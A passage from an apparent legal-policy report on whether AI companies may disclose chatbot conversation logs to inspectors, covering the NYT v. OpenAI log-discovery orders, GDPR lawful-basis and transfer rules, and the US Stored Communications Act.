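| Replacing names in the text | What kind of task the model did | Which model gave the reply, because an altered prompt breaks the exact replay; anything that depends on a name, such as a laboratory's |
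| Topic summaries | The main uses of a model; unusual activity across many accounts | Whether any one conversation broke the rules |
| Differentially private totals | How many users or requests fell into a category | Whether a rare violation happened; what anybody wrote |

### The ChatGPT logs in the New York copyright case

The largest practical test of de-identified conversation logs so far comes from a copyright case. The New York Times, other publishers and some authors are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their work to train AI models. They wanted to see how often ChatGPT repeats that work to its users. District Judge Sidney Stein hears the combined cases in Manhattan, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang decides most disputes about evidence.

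To preserve evidence, Wang first ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to keep all the output logs that it would otherwise delete. Three days later, Wang (2025) denied OpenAI's request to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that Stein left the order in place in June. He thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they were infringing copyright. The order stopped applying to new conversations in late September. Until then, it barred OpenAI from erasing a chat even if the user had asked it to. An inspection agreement with a long retention period might have the same effect.

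#### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

In May 2025 the news publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered up to 20 million in June. In July the publishers asked the court for 120 million, but they then accepted 20 million as a start. In August they sent OpenAI a list of almost 20 million conversations, which they had picked from metadata without seeing the text. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and left out temporary chats, deleted chats and the business version of ChatGPT.

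The publishers wanted so many conversations because they and their expert estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% were relevant to their claims of copying. At that rate, a sample of 20 million would contain about 200 to 1,200 relevant conversations, and a sample of 1.4 billion would contain about 14,000 to 84,000.

OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from the same estimate. When the publishers asked for the whole sample in October, OpenAI replied that over 99.99% of it had nothing to do with their articles. It offered to search the sample for keywords and runs of words that matched the publishers' work, and to hand over only the conversations it found. It would use classifiers to describe the remaining conversations, so that nobody on the publishers' side had to read them.

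An inspectorate looking for a rare violation would face the same dispute, since nearly everyone in its sample would be innocent.

#### The orders

On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million de-identified conversations. She wrote that the company had not explained why its users would not be protected by the de-identification and the existing protective order, which limited what the parties could do with evidence. She also cited *Concord v. Anthropic*, a California case in which music publishers had obtained an entire sample of five million records of prompts and replies.

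*Concord* was a weak precedent on users' privacy. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had offered to produce that sample, so the court had never weighed Anthropic's users' interests against disclosure. The sentence Wang quoted from the California ruling is about the music publishers' need for privacy while they reviewed the records.

OpenAI's better argument was that de-identified logs could still contain sensitive information. Its process removed names, contact details and numeric identifiers, but the company had not designed it to remove medical details, personal finances, trading strategies or confidential source code. OpenAI also complained of a double standard, because Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its own staff's AI logs. Susskind (2026), in *Discoverability of AI Data*, explains that Wang had found those logs irrelevant to the central issue and too burdensome to produce.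 The Times would have had to review more than 80,000 entries for legally privileged material, which the court estimated would take over 1,300 hours.

That is about a minute per entry. At that speed, one person would need more than 150 years of full-time work to de-identify 20 million conversations. Only software can de-identify logs on this scale, and people can check just a small part of its output.

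Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported that Wang denied reconsideration on 2 December, this time addressing relevance directly. She found that conversations that copied the publishers' articles were relevant to their claims, and that the others were relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence because they showed what else people did with ChatGPT. This also distinguished the case from a 2021 dispute about the weight-loss app Noom, in which another New York judge had let the plaintiffs see only customer chats that matched search terms.

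Stein affirmed both orders on 5 January 2026. He wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs (quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). He relied on the combined protection of the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and the protective order.

OpenAI relied mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which an appeals court stopped the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped phone calls because a judge had not limited it to relevant calls. Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal blog, reports that Stein saw a much weaker privacy interest in the ChatGPT logs, because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and nobody disputed that the company held them lawfully. He also found no rule that a court must choose the least intrusive method. The blog adds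 that a party that controls the search tool also controls what the other side can verify. Inspectors would have the same objection if a company offered to search its own logs and report the results.

#### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI had already produced the sample on 15 December, while its objection was pending. In a later motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) said the company had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing in January, Wang mentioned 15.4 million logs and over a thousand redactions in each. She called the material "unusable". OpenAI described its redactions as "intentionally robust".

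AOL removed too little to protect its users, while OpenAI removed so much that the evidence lost its value. A company under investigation may redact too much to protect its users, itself, or both, and a reader who sees only the redacted logs cannot tell which. To check, inspectors could have a neutral reader compare a few hundred redacted entries with the originals.

The sample had also changed since the publishers chose it. According to their motion, OpenAI substituted more than a million conversations because it had kept deleting logs, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers' expert thought the substitutions skewed the results. Hash commitments made when the logs were created would have exposed any substitution, although they could not have restored the deleted conversations.

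On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). According to Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026), the parties were to discuss privacy safeguards in a confidential settlement conference. Outsiders therefore cannot compare those safeguards with the ones for the first sample.

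In their July sanctions motion, the publishers alleged that OpenAI had misled the court for two years about its ability to search its logs, and that it had held 78 million de-identified conversations while arguing about the cost of preparing 20 million. An OpenAI spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). In August the company told the court that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). The motion appears to be undecided. In September the parties asked Stein to rule on fair use without a trial, and by November he had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026).

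#### Why inspectors could not simply rely on the ruling

OpenAI based its two objections to handing over the sample on the federal rules on evidence, which require disclosure to be proportionate, and on a general right to privacy. It did not cite the Stored Communications Act in either objection, so Stein's ruling is little help in deciding whether the Act would let a company give the same logs to an inspectorate. OpenAI did invoke the Act in a different case in California, about the ChatGPT conversations of the Tumbler Ridge school shooter. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the argument failed on 3 December 2026, but that dispute was about keeping court records sealed.

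The New York judges could also punish anyone who misused the logs, because the publishers, their lawyers and their experts were all subject to the court. An inspectorate would lack that kind of control. If inspectors worked for a foreign government, no judge in the company's country could do much about a copy that government already held. Stein relied on the protective order as one of three safeguards, so his reasoning would apply to inspections only if they had an enforceable substitute.

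The case also did not test whether the de-identification worked. The publishers were looking for their own articles and had no reason to identify users. No public report says that anyone tried to re-identify people in the sample, so the absence of a known leak is weak evidence that a determined state would fail. Wang described the logs as "anonymized", but she did not have to apply the EU's test for anonymity. She had to decide whether disclosure was proportionate in a lawsuit, and a US court can find that it is even if some users remain traceable.

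Inspectors could still copy some of the procedure, especially if they settle the sampling method before anyone has a reason to dispute it. In another copyright case, Sony Music and the AI music company Udio hired a neutral statistician to help them agree on a representative sample of Udio's logs. On 1 December 2026 a judge gave Udio until 18 December to produce the sample, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). A statistician can draw such a sample from a list of dates and entry numbers without reading any prompts.

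## What the GDPR requires before logs are disclosed to inspectors

Conversations usually remain personal data after de-identification, at least for the company that holds the originals, so the company has to justify showing them to inspectors. It needs a lawful basis for the disclosure and, if the disclosure is also an international transfer, a ground for the transfer. A new EU or national law could provide both. Without such a law, a company would struggle to justify regular inspections of its users' prompts.

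### Companies and inspections that the GDPR covers

Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to companies established in the EU, wherever they store their data. It also applies to companies elsewhere when they offer goods or services to people in the EU, even free of charge, or monitor what those people do there. A Californian developer with no European office is subject to the GDPR when it handles the chats of a user in the Netherlands, but ordinarily not when it handles those of a user in Canada. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) apply this test to each use of data, not to a company as a whole.

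EU law would still apply to inspections under an agreement between only the US and China, because American chatbots have many users in Europe. Inspectors could leave those users out of their samples, but a company could then hide forbidden work by running it through European accounts.

Renting chips in the EU brings more data under the GDPR. If an American developer has a European data centre process its American customers' prompts, the data centre has its own duties as a processor. The EDPB treats even the return of the data to the developer as a transfer.

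Under Article 2(2), the GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security, or to member states' activities under the EU's common foreign and security policy. These exclusions are of little help to a private company, even if governments call AI inspections a matter of national security or foreign policy.

The Court of Justice dealt with national security in *Privacy International* (2020), a challenge to the British intelligence agencies' bulk collection of communications data. The British government argued that EU law did not apply. The Court disagreed, according to *CJEU Case C-623/17 / Judgment*, a summary by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. It held that the EU directive on privacy in electronic communications covers a law that lets an authority require communications providers to forward traffic and location data to security agencies. EU law applies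 to the provider's disclosure even if the agencies' own work is outside it, and the Court reasoned in the same way about the GDPR.

The Court also held that a state may not require providers to hand over such data about everyone indiscriminately. An AI developer is probably not a communications provider under that directive, but the same objection would apply to a law that gave an inspectorate a continuous copy of every inference log.

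The GDPR's foreign policy exclusion covers only the activities of member states. A ministry negotiating with China may therefore be exempt from the GDPR while the company that supplies it with logs is not. Once a security service has the logs, it may be able to pass them to another state without following the GDPR, which does not cover exchanges between authorities for national security. A civilian AI regulator would find it harder to claim the national security exclusion.

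### The lawful basis

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) set out a two-step test for disclosures to foreign authorities. The company must first have a lawful basis and follow the GDPR's general principles, and then comply with the rules on transfers in Chapter V. A foreign authority's request is not enough by itself to meet either step.

*Legal obligation* is the most secure basis for an inspection. The obligation must come from EU law or the law of a member state to which the company is subject. It must also serve a public interest and be proportionate. An American statute or a Chinese order does not count, even if the penalty for ignoring it is severe. An international agreement can create the obligation if it is specific enough and allows foreign authorities to make requests directly to companies in the EU. A treaty clause that only required governments to "facilitate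 verification" would probably be too vague. The EU or a member state would then have to pass a law specifying who may demand which records.

*Public task* may be available if a law permits a company to cooperate with inspectors without requiring it to. This basis also depends on EU or national law. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook combining its users' accounts with data from other websites and apps, the Court of Justice (CJEU) thought it unlikely that a commercial social network had been entrusted with a public task. The same doubt would apply to an AI company unless a law clearly gave it such a task. Users also have a right to object to the use of their data on this basis, but not when the company is under a legal obligation.

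The *legitimate interests* basis requires no special law, so a company would probably try it first for a voluntary inspection. The company or a third party must have a legitimate interest, using the data must be necessary for that interest, and the users' rights and interests must not outweigh it. The use is unnecessary if a less intrusive method would work just as well, so a company could not rely on this basis to show inspectors prompts as proof of a total of chip-hours, for example. The CJEU considers what users can reasonably expect when it weighs the interests, and few users expect a foreign official to read their chats.

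The Court also held that Meta could not, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with the police to prevent crime, because this was unrelated to its business. An AI company could argue that an inspection is different because it concerns the company's own conduct. If the company has to prove that it runs only approved models, the proof matters to its business in a way that reporting its users' crimes does not.

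That argument seems reasonable for a small sample that a private auditor reads under strict confidentiality, but it is much weaker for regular disclosure to a rival state. The EDPB accepts legitimate interests as a basis for answering foreign authorities only in exceptional circumstances. In an earlier opinion on law enforcement requests, it concluded that users' rights outweighed a company's interest in avoiding foreign penalties.

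*Consent* must be freely given. According to the CJEU, users must be free to refuse uses of their data that the service does not need and still be offered an equivalent service, if necessary for an appropriate fee. Anyone doing forbidden work would refuse to let inspectors see their logs. Users who agree still cannot consent for the relatives, patients or colleagues mentioned in their prompts. The EDPB also considers consent usually inappropriate when an authority is exercising its powers.

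Two more bases in Article 6, contract and vital interests, are not much use here. A company does not need an inspection to perform its contract with a chatbot user, and the EDPB rules out the contract basis for foreign authorities' requests. Vital interests covers threats to somebody's life. The Court refused to let Meta use this basis in a "purely abstract and preventive manner", which weighs against arguing that an AI agreement protects everyone's life by preventing a catastrophe. The basis might still apply to a specific and imminent danger.

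### New purposes and sensitive prompts

Even if a company has a lawful basis for disclosing logs to inspectors, Article 5 prohibits it from using personal data in ways that conflict with the purposes for which it collected the data. The company must specify those purposes when it collects the data. Most companies keep inference logs to run the service, detect abuse and fix faults, so checking compliance with an international agreement is a new purpose.

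Article 6(4) lists what a company must consider when deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original ones. The factors include the connection between the purposes, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences for users, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation. If the company itself replayed some prompts and gave inspectors only the number of matches, it could probably defend the new purpose as compatible. It would have a much weaker case for handing the text to foreign officials. The company does not need this assessment if an EU or national law authorises the new use as a necessary and proportionate way to protect an objective such as public security.

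Sensitive data is a bigger obstacle to voluntary inspections. Article 9 prohibits the use of data that reveals, among other things, a person's health, sex life, political opinions or religion, unless one of its exceptions applies. Legitimate interests are not among those exceptions, so a company with a good argument under Article 6 could still have no right to show inspectors a prompt about a user's depression.

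A single sensitive prompt may bring the whole sample under the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data. In *Meta*, the CJEU held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when collecting them, the ban covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies. The ruling also covers sensitive information about people other than the user, so a question about a sister's miscarriage counts.

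The Court was discussing the collection of data, not a sample that a company draws later, after it has had time to filter the data. But filters are unreliable, so a company that relied on one would take a considerable legal risk.

The exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public" does not cover private chats, because the Court requires the person to have clearly chosen to make the information available to an unlimited number of people. The most suitable exception is Article 9(2)(g), on substantial public interest, which requires a proportionate EU or national law with specific safeguards for the people concerned. Even if legislators think of AI inspections as checks on machines, a law on these inspections should therefore mention sensitive data expressly.

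### Cloud providers and their customers

Under Article 28, a cloud provider that acts as a processor may depart from its customer's documented instructions only if EU or national law requires it to. The EDPB says that a provider that receives a request from a foreign authority must tell the customer without undue delay and should follow the customer's instructions about the request. The provider may keep the request secret from the customer only if EU or national law prohibits disclosure on important grounds of public interest.

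A provider that gives inspectors the data against its customer's instructions becomes a controller for that disclosure. It then needs its own lawful basis and is responsible for any violation. The EDPB also expects customers to consider, before hiring a provider, whether foreign law could make the provider break their instructions. A European hospital that stores patient records with an American company should consider this even if the servers are in Frankfurt.

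Providers could write a standing permission for inspections into their contracts. By signing, the hospital would instruct the provider to cooperate, but the hospital would still need its own lawful basis and an exception for the medical data. A law that directly required providers to cooperate would be simpler, because they would not need permission from thousands of customers, some of whom might have good reasons to refuse.

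### When a disclosure is a transfer

The GDPR does not define a transfer. The EDPB treats a disclosure as a transfer if it meets all three of these criteria:

1. The controller or processor that discloses the data is subject to the GDPR for that use of the data.
2. It sends the data to a different controller or processor, or makes the data available to one in some other way.
3. The recipient is in a non-EU country or is an international organisation.

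Making data available includes giving someone a password or letting them view a screen remotely from abroad. It is less clear whether an inspector reading a screen inside an EU data centre also counts as a transfer.

Disclosing data can count as a transfer under the GDPR even if the data stays in the same country. A user in Rome who types a prompt into a Californian chatbot does not make a transfer, because she is neither a controller nor a processor. But if the developer later shows her prompt to an American official in the same building, the developer makes a transfer from one US organisation to another. Many companies would not expect this, since their copy of the data was in California from the start.

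Sending a log to an international organisation is a transfer under the GDPR wherever the organisation is based, even if its offices are in Vienna. The regulation's definition includes any body that two or more countries set up by agreement, so a joint US-Chinese inspectorate would qualify.

### Grounds for a transfer

Under Chapter V of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), a company should first look for a European Commission decision that the recipient's country or organisation protects data adequately. If there is none, it should look for appropriate safeguards under Article 46. It may use Article 49's exceptions for specific situations, which the law calls derogations, only if it finds neither.

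| Ground | What it requires | Use for an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy decision, Article 45 | The Commission examines the recipient's laws, public authorities' access to data, independent supervision and legal remedies | Good if a decision covers the inspectorate. The 2023 decision on the US covers companies that join a certification scheme, not federal agencies. China has no decision |
| Binding agreement between public bodies, Article 46(2)(a) | Enforceable rights and effective remedies for the people in the logs | The best fit for a treaty inspectorate |
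| Standard contractual clauses, Article 46(2)(c) | A contract in the Commission's wording, which the recipient must be able to honour under its own country's law | Possible for a private auditor abroad; unlikely for a government |
| Explicit consent, Article 49(1)(a) | Each user agrees to the specific transfer after learning about its risks | Impractical, and forbidden users would refuse |
| Important public interest, Article 49(1)(d) | A public interest that EU or national law recognises, and strict necessity | Perhaps for a single investigation; doubtful for regular sampling |
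| Legal claims, Article 49(1)(e) | An occasional transfer with a close connection to a specific legal procedure | Perhaps when a company defends itself against a formal accusation |
| Compelling legitimate interests, Article 49(1) | A transfer that is not repetitive and concerns few people; the company informs its regulator and the people concerned | At most, one small inspection |

An agreement on inspections would count as an appropriate safeguard only if it protected the people whose data is in the logs as well as the states that signed it. The EDPB wants protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU, including limits on passing the data on. A treaty that omitted these protections could oblige the company to disclose the logs without giving it a legal ground for transferring them.

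The public interest derogation is the most likely alternative, and the EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2018 on derogations of Article 49 under Regulation 2016/679* (2018) interpret it narrowly. For example, the derogation does not cover a transfer to a foreign authority investigating terrorism merely because the EU also has laws against terrorism. EU or national law must indicate that transfers of this kind serve an important public interest, which can include reciprocal cooperation between countries.

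An international agreement can help establish that interest if the EU or its member states are parties to it. A US-China agreement would not count, even if most European governments approved of it.

The guidelines also restrict how often a company can use the derogation. Public interest transfers may be more than occasional, but they may not be large-scale and systematic. If a whistleblower reported that a company had run a forbidden model on a particular weekend, inspectors might obtain a sample from that weekend under the derogation, but they probably could not obtain one every month.

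A court might be more permissive than the EDPB, whose guidelines do not bind the courts. Article 49(1)(d) does not mention frequency, and the GDPR's examples in Recital 112 include exchanges between tax, customs and competition authorities, which are often routine. But the Court of Justice has repeatedly held that exceptions to data protection must not go beyond what is strictly necessary, so it would be unwise to count on a court accepting this argument if an agreement depended on monthly samples.

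### Demands from foreign authorities

Under Article 48, a foreign court's judgment or a foreign authority's decision demanding personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, between that country and the EU or a member state. The EDPB applies this to any official request from a foreign public body to a company in the EU, whatever the request's name or purpose. Article 48 applies even if the company could refuse without penalty.

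The article does not completely ban answering such requests, but it is not itself a ground for transfer. Without an agreement, the company may still disclose the data voluntarily if it has a lawful basis and a ground for transfer elsewhere in Chapter V. If there is an agreement, the company must still check whether it contains the necessary safeguards.

Many existing agreements let governments ask each other for evidence but do not let them approach foreign companies directly. Under such an agreement, a company that receives a direct request should generally refer the foreign authority to the company's own government. In June 2025 the EDPB knew of few agreements that allowed direct requests, and the one it cited, a protocol to the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, was not yet in force. An AI agreement that gave inspectors direct access would therefore have few precedents.

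An international organisation is not an authority of a foreign country, so Article 48 does not apply to its requests. But the company still needs a lawful basis for disclosing the logs and a ground under Chapter V for transferring them to the organisation.

The organisation may also have legal immunity, which the GDPR does not remove. If its staff leaked a sample, users might be unable to sue it in a European court and would have to turn to the company instead. EU regulators would probably also act against the company. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them ban a use of data, fine the company, or suspend data flows to a foreign recipient or an international organisation.

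The company may have to deal with more than one regulator. A company with its EU headquarters in Dublin normally answers mainly to the Irish data protection authority for its cross-border activities. This arrangement does not apply where the lawful basis is a legal obligation or a public task. If France and Germany each passed a law on log inspections, each country's regulator would supervise what the company did under that country's law, and the two might disagree about how much of a log inspectors should see.

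### Keeping logs for inspectors

Inspectors can examine a log only if the company still has it, but Article 5 prohibits a company from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purposes require. If a developer needs its logs for 30 days to investigate abuse and an inspectorate wants it to keep them for two years, the extra 23 months need a separate justification.

Legitimate interests are unlikely to provide a legal basis for keeping conversations solely for inspectors. Following *Meta*, the EDPB says that a private company cannot use this basis to stockpile data in case law enforcement authorities ask for it later, if the storage is unrelated to its own business. AI inspections differ somewhat, because an AI inspectorate is not a police force and a company has more interest in proving its own compliance than in helping to solve other people's crimes. But it is hard to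 argue that a company's business needs conversations it would delete if there were no inspections.

The company would therefore need a law requiring it to keep the logs. In *Meta*, the CJEU left open the possibility of such a law and asked the German court to determine whether Meta was legally obliged to store data preventively for national authorities. The law would have to be proportionate and the storage strictly necessary. A foreign order, such as the one that made OpenAI preserve its logs for the New York copyright case, is not a legal obligation under Article 6.

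A law is more likely to be proportionate if it does not require the company to keep everything. At the traffic level of OpenRouter, the routing service in the earlier sampling calculation, a year of requests would total about 120 billion. Instead of keeping them all, the company could send the inspectorate a hash commitment to each day's log. A random draw that the company could not predict would then select 3,200 of that day's requests to keep, and the company would delete the rest on its usual schedule. After a year it would have about 1.2 million requests.

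The inspectorate would lose the ability to investigate past activity. If a whistleblower came forward in November about a customer's work in March, nearly all of that customer's conversations would be gone. Schemes in which inspectors hold only fingerprints of network traffic and later demand the originals would work only if the demand came before the originals were deleted. Legislators could allow a longer retention period for records without free text, such as chip-hours and model versions.

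Users can also ask a company to erase their conversations. The company may refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep them. Without such a law, it might have to erase a conversation already drawn for inspection.

### One demand, three senders and recipients

Suppose an American AI company has a subsidiary in Dublin, which is the controller for European users' chats and stores them in Ireland. Someone demands 3,200 randomly selected entries from the inference log, including the exact prompts, to check which model answered them.

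If a US agency sends the demand to the Dublin subsidiary, Article 48 applies. The US has no agreement with the EU or Ireland on inspecting AI logs, so the agency cannot enforce its demand in Ireland. The subsidiary could cooperate voluntarily if it met the GDPR's other requirements, but it almost certainly could not meet them. American law does not create a legal obligation under Article 6, and the users' rights would probably outweigh the subsidiary's interest in cooperating. No exception lets it disclose the sensitive prompts, and it has no ground for the transfer because the adequacy decision on the US does not cover the agency. The subsidiary should refuse, though it could offer totals that identify nobody.

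The agency might instead send its demand to the parent company in California, which would then ask its Dublin subsidiary for the entries. According to the EDPB, Article 48 does not apply here, because an American authority is dealing with an American company. Sending the data from Dublin to California is still a transfer, though the adequacy decision may cover it if the parent has joined the certification scheme. Even then, the subsidiary has no lawful basis for sending the prompts to California for this purpose, and no exception for the sensitive ones.

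The parent would also have to justify its own disclosure to the agency if the GDPR applied to its handling of the chats. If it held them only as the subsidiary's processor, it would need the subsidiary's instructions to disclose them. American law may nevertheless compel the parent to disclose data it controls abroad. It could then face a penalty in the US for refusing and one in the EU for complying.

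A treaty inspectorate that sent the same demand to Dublin would have a much better chance of success if the EU had joined the treaty and passed a regulation to implement it. The regulation could oblige the subsidiary to disclose the sample, and it could also authorise the new purpose and provide an exception for sensitive data. The treaty could contain the safeguards for the transfer, or the Commission could adopt an adequacy decision for the inspectorate. The subsidiary could then hand over the entries, but only as many as the check required.

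If the US and China created the inspectorate without the EU, its demand would be barely stronger than the agency's. Article 48 would not apply, but the subsidiary would have no legal obligation to answer and probably no ground for the transfer. The EU could pass a law recognising that the inspections serve an important public interest. On the EDPB's reading of Article 49, that law would allow the subsidiary to send an occasional sample in response to a specific suspicion, but monthly samples would require an agreement between the EU and the inspectorate with safeguards for the people in the logs.

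## What US communications privacy law forbids and allows

The Californian parent company in that example must also follow US communications privacy law, which protects the substance of a message even if no one can tell who wrote it. Removing every clue to a prompt's author would therefore not help the company comply.

Two federal statutes matter most. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) covers messages that a provider has stored, such as last week's conversations in an inference log. The Wiretap Act of 1968, which Congress extended to electronic messages in 1986, covers the capture of messages on their way from sender to recipient.

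### The ban on disclosing content

The SCA applies to two kinds of provider. An *electronic communication service* lets its users send or receive messages, as an email company does. A *remote computing service* offers the public computer storage or processing, as a cloud company does. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2702, a provider of either kind that serves the public may not knowingly divulge the content of customers' communications to "any person or entity", which includes US agencies, foreign states, international organisations and private auditors.

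An email company must protect content while it is in "electronic storage", which means temporary storage during transmission or storage for backup. A cloud company must protect content that it holds on a customer's behalf solely to provide storage or processing.

The U.S. Code defines the contents of a communication to include any information about its "substance, purport, or meaning," so even a one-line summary of a single conversation is probably content. The number of people who asked about protein design last month is probably not content, because it does not reveal what any particular message was about.

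A company also divulges a prompt when it lets an inspector read it on a screen in the company's own building, even if the inspector takes no copy. Limiting inspectors to on-site review therefore does not avoid the ban. If a program replays the prompts and shows the inspector only the number of matches, the company can reasonably argue that it divulged no content.

Section 2702 has nine exceptions for content, but few could help an inspectorate. One allows disclosure that is "necessarily incident" to providing the service or to protecting the provider's rights or property. That might cover an auditor whom the company hires to find security faults. It is harder to apply to inspectors who report to a rival state, because the company does not need them to provide the chatbot.

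Another exception lets a provider disclose content in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but only to US federal or state bodies. If foreign inspectors warned a company that one of its customers was about to release a pathogen, the company could show the customer's conversation to the FBI but not to the inspectors.

### Demands from US authorities

Section 2703, also in the U.S. Code, sets out how federal and state authorities can compel a provider to disclose data. They need a warrant for content that an email company has stored for 180 days or less. The 1986 rules still allow a subpoena or a court order, with notice to the customer, for older content and for content that a cloud company holds.

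In practice, investigators get a warrant for the contents of all stored communications. A federal appeals court held in *Warshak* (2010) that the Constitution requires one for stored email of any age. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie* that police carry out a search when they obtain a person's location history from Google. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) reports that the Court rejected the argument that people give up their privacy by using an online service, but did not rule on chatbots.

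A warrant requires probable cause to believe that a search will find evidence of a crime. A request for a random sample of 3,200 prompts could not meet that standard, because nobody suspects the people who wrote them. If Congress made it a crime to violate an AI agreement, prosecutors could get a warrant for a particular suspect's logs, but routine sampling would still need a different legal basis.

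An agency can demand some non-content records with only a subpoena under a federal or state statute: a customer's name and address, session times, types of service, network addresses and means of payment. From these it could learn who rented a cluster and for how long. The subpoena does not cover how many chip-hours the customer used. To compel that record without the customer's consent, the agency would ordinarily need a warrant or a court order, and a judge can issue the order only if the record is relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation.

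An agency seeking a court order can also require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if it renews the request. This could save evidence after a whistleblower's report, but it would not support routinely storing logs for later inspections.

### The case that the Act covers chatbots

Whether the SCA protects a conversation with a chatbot is uncertain. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) found no reported decision that squarely addressed the question, but predicted that courts would hold that it does. It compared chatbots with Facebook and MySpace. In 2010, a federal court treated those two sites as both kinds of provider covered by the SCA when it limited a civil subpoena for users' private messages.

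In a March 2026 lecture, *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Stanford legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn sets out the argument that this law covers people's exchanges with hosted AI models. She points out that courts have treated traffic between a person and a website as electronic communication for over 20 years, even though only a computer answers. Courts have also counted search queries and the information people enter in web forms as content. A prompt is very similar, and a model's reply plainly reveals the substance of the exchange. She quotes the surveillance law specialists Richard Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who argue that a prompt is content "even if there is no second party or communicant".

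Federal investigators seem to share this view. In September 2025 they obtained a warrant to identify a ChatGPT user whom they suspected of running websites with child sexual abuse material. The suspect had told an undercover agent about some of his ChatGPT conversations, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting Q from *Star Trek*. Investigators used these conversations to specify the account in the warrant, and demanded the user's name, network addresses and session history (Congressional Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, 2026). OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet (Pfefferkorn, *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, 2025).

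The agent cited the SCA in his affidavit, though Pfefferkorn warns that he may simply have copied the wording from an earlier warrant for email. The FBI later used a warrant to get a stalking suspect's prompts from xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. That warrant is sealed, so its legal basis is not public. In June 2026 a judge in Manhattan refused to cancel another warrant to OpenAI, for the ChatGPT records of a man charged with securities fraud.

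The companies' behaviour supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's policy is to disclose content to law enforcement only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, and the company relied on the SCA in the Tumbler Ridge dispute. xAI's policy is vaguer and also mentions subpoenas and court orders. Neither policy determines what the statute means, but a company that has told users it requires a warrant would find it awkward to tell inspectors that none is necessary.

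The September 2025 warrant also suggests that OpenAI can find an account from the words of a conversation. Inspectors might want to search all users' conversations in the same way for forbidden work. In a 2026 report for Lawfare, the law professor Paul Ohm argues that the SCA probably does not authorise this kind of search, which goes through everyone's data to find a suspect.

### The case against

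Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a panel of privacy lawyers at a 2026 conference agreed that many chatbots probably count as both kinds of provider. The panel also thought that the Act's outdated definitions could lead a court to disagree. The Act does not cover every company with a website. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that the airline JetBlue was neither kind of provider when it gave passenger records to a contractor for a military security study. A chatbot company fits the definition of a remote computing service much better than JetBlue did, because it sells the processing of its customers' text, whereas JetBlue sold flights.

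#### The company as addressee

Even if the SCA covers an inspected company, the company could argue that it is the intended recipient of its users' messages. The SCA allows disclosure with the consent of "an addressee or intended recipient", so the company could then consent to disclosing those messages. It could also claim to be the originator of the model's replies and consent to disclosing them. In 2001 a federal court in New York accepted a related argument for websites that had let the advertising company DoubleClick collect what visitors sent them.

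The rule for remote computing services weighs against this argument. It protects content that a provider receives electronically from a customer and content created by "computer processing" of what the customer sent. Although Congress wrote those words in 1986, they describe prompts and replies very well. If receiving a customer's data made the provider its addressee, a cloud company could consent to disclosing any file it stored, and the ban on disclosure would protect almost nothing. Congress could also have excluded messages to the provider itself, as it did in a similar ban in the Wiretap Act.

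#### Conversations the company uses for itself

US communications privacy law bars remote computing services from disclosing content that they hold "solely" to provide storage or processing to the customer. Many AI companies also use conversations to train new models, so they could argue that the ban does not apply to them.

In July 2024, the California Court of Appeal accepted a similar argument about social media. Adrian Pina, who was charged with murdering his brother, wanted two years of his brother's messages from Snap and Meta to support a claim of self-defence. The companies refused, citing the SCA. The court held that the SCA did not restrict the companies, because they could access and use their customers' information for their own business.

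Pell and Salgado (2024) object in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* that no other court has ruled this way and that nearly everything a company does has a commercial purpose. They argue that checking messages for viruses or illegal images is part of running a service, and that the Act does not require backup to be the only reason for storing a message. They also warn that the ruling would let providers sell messages to data brokers or give them to governments around the world.

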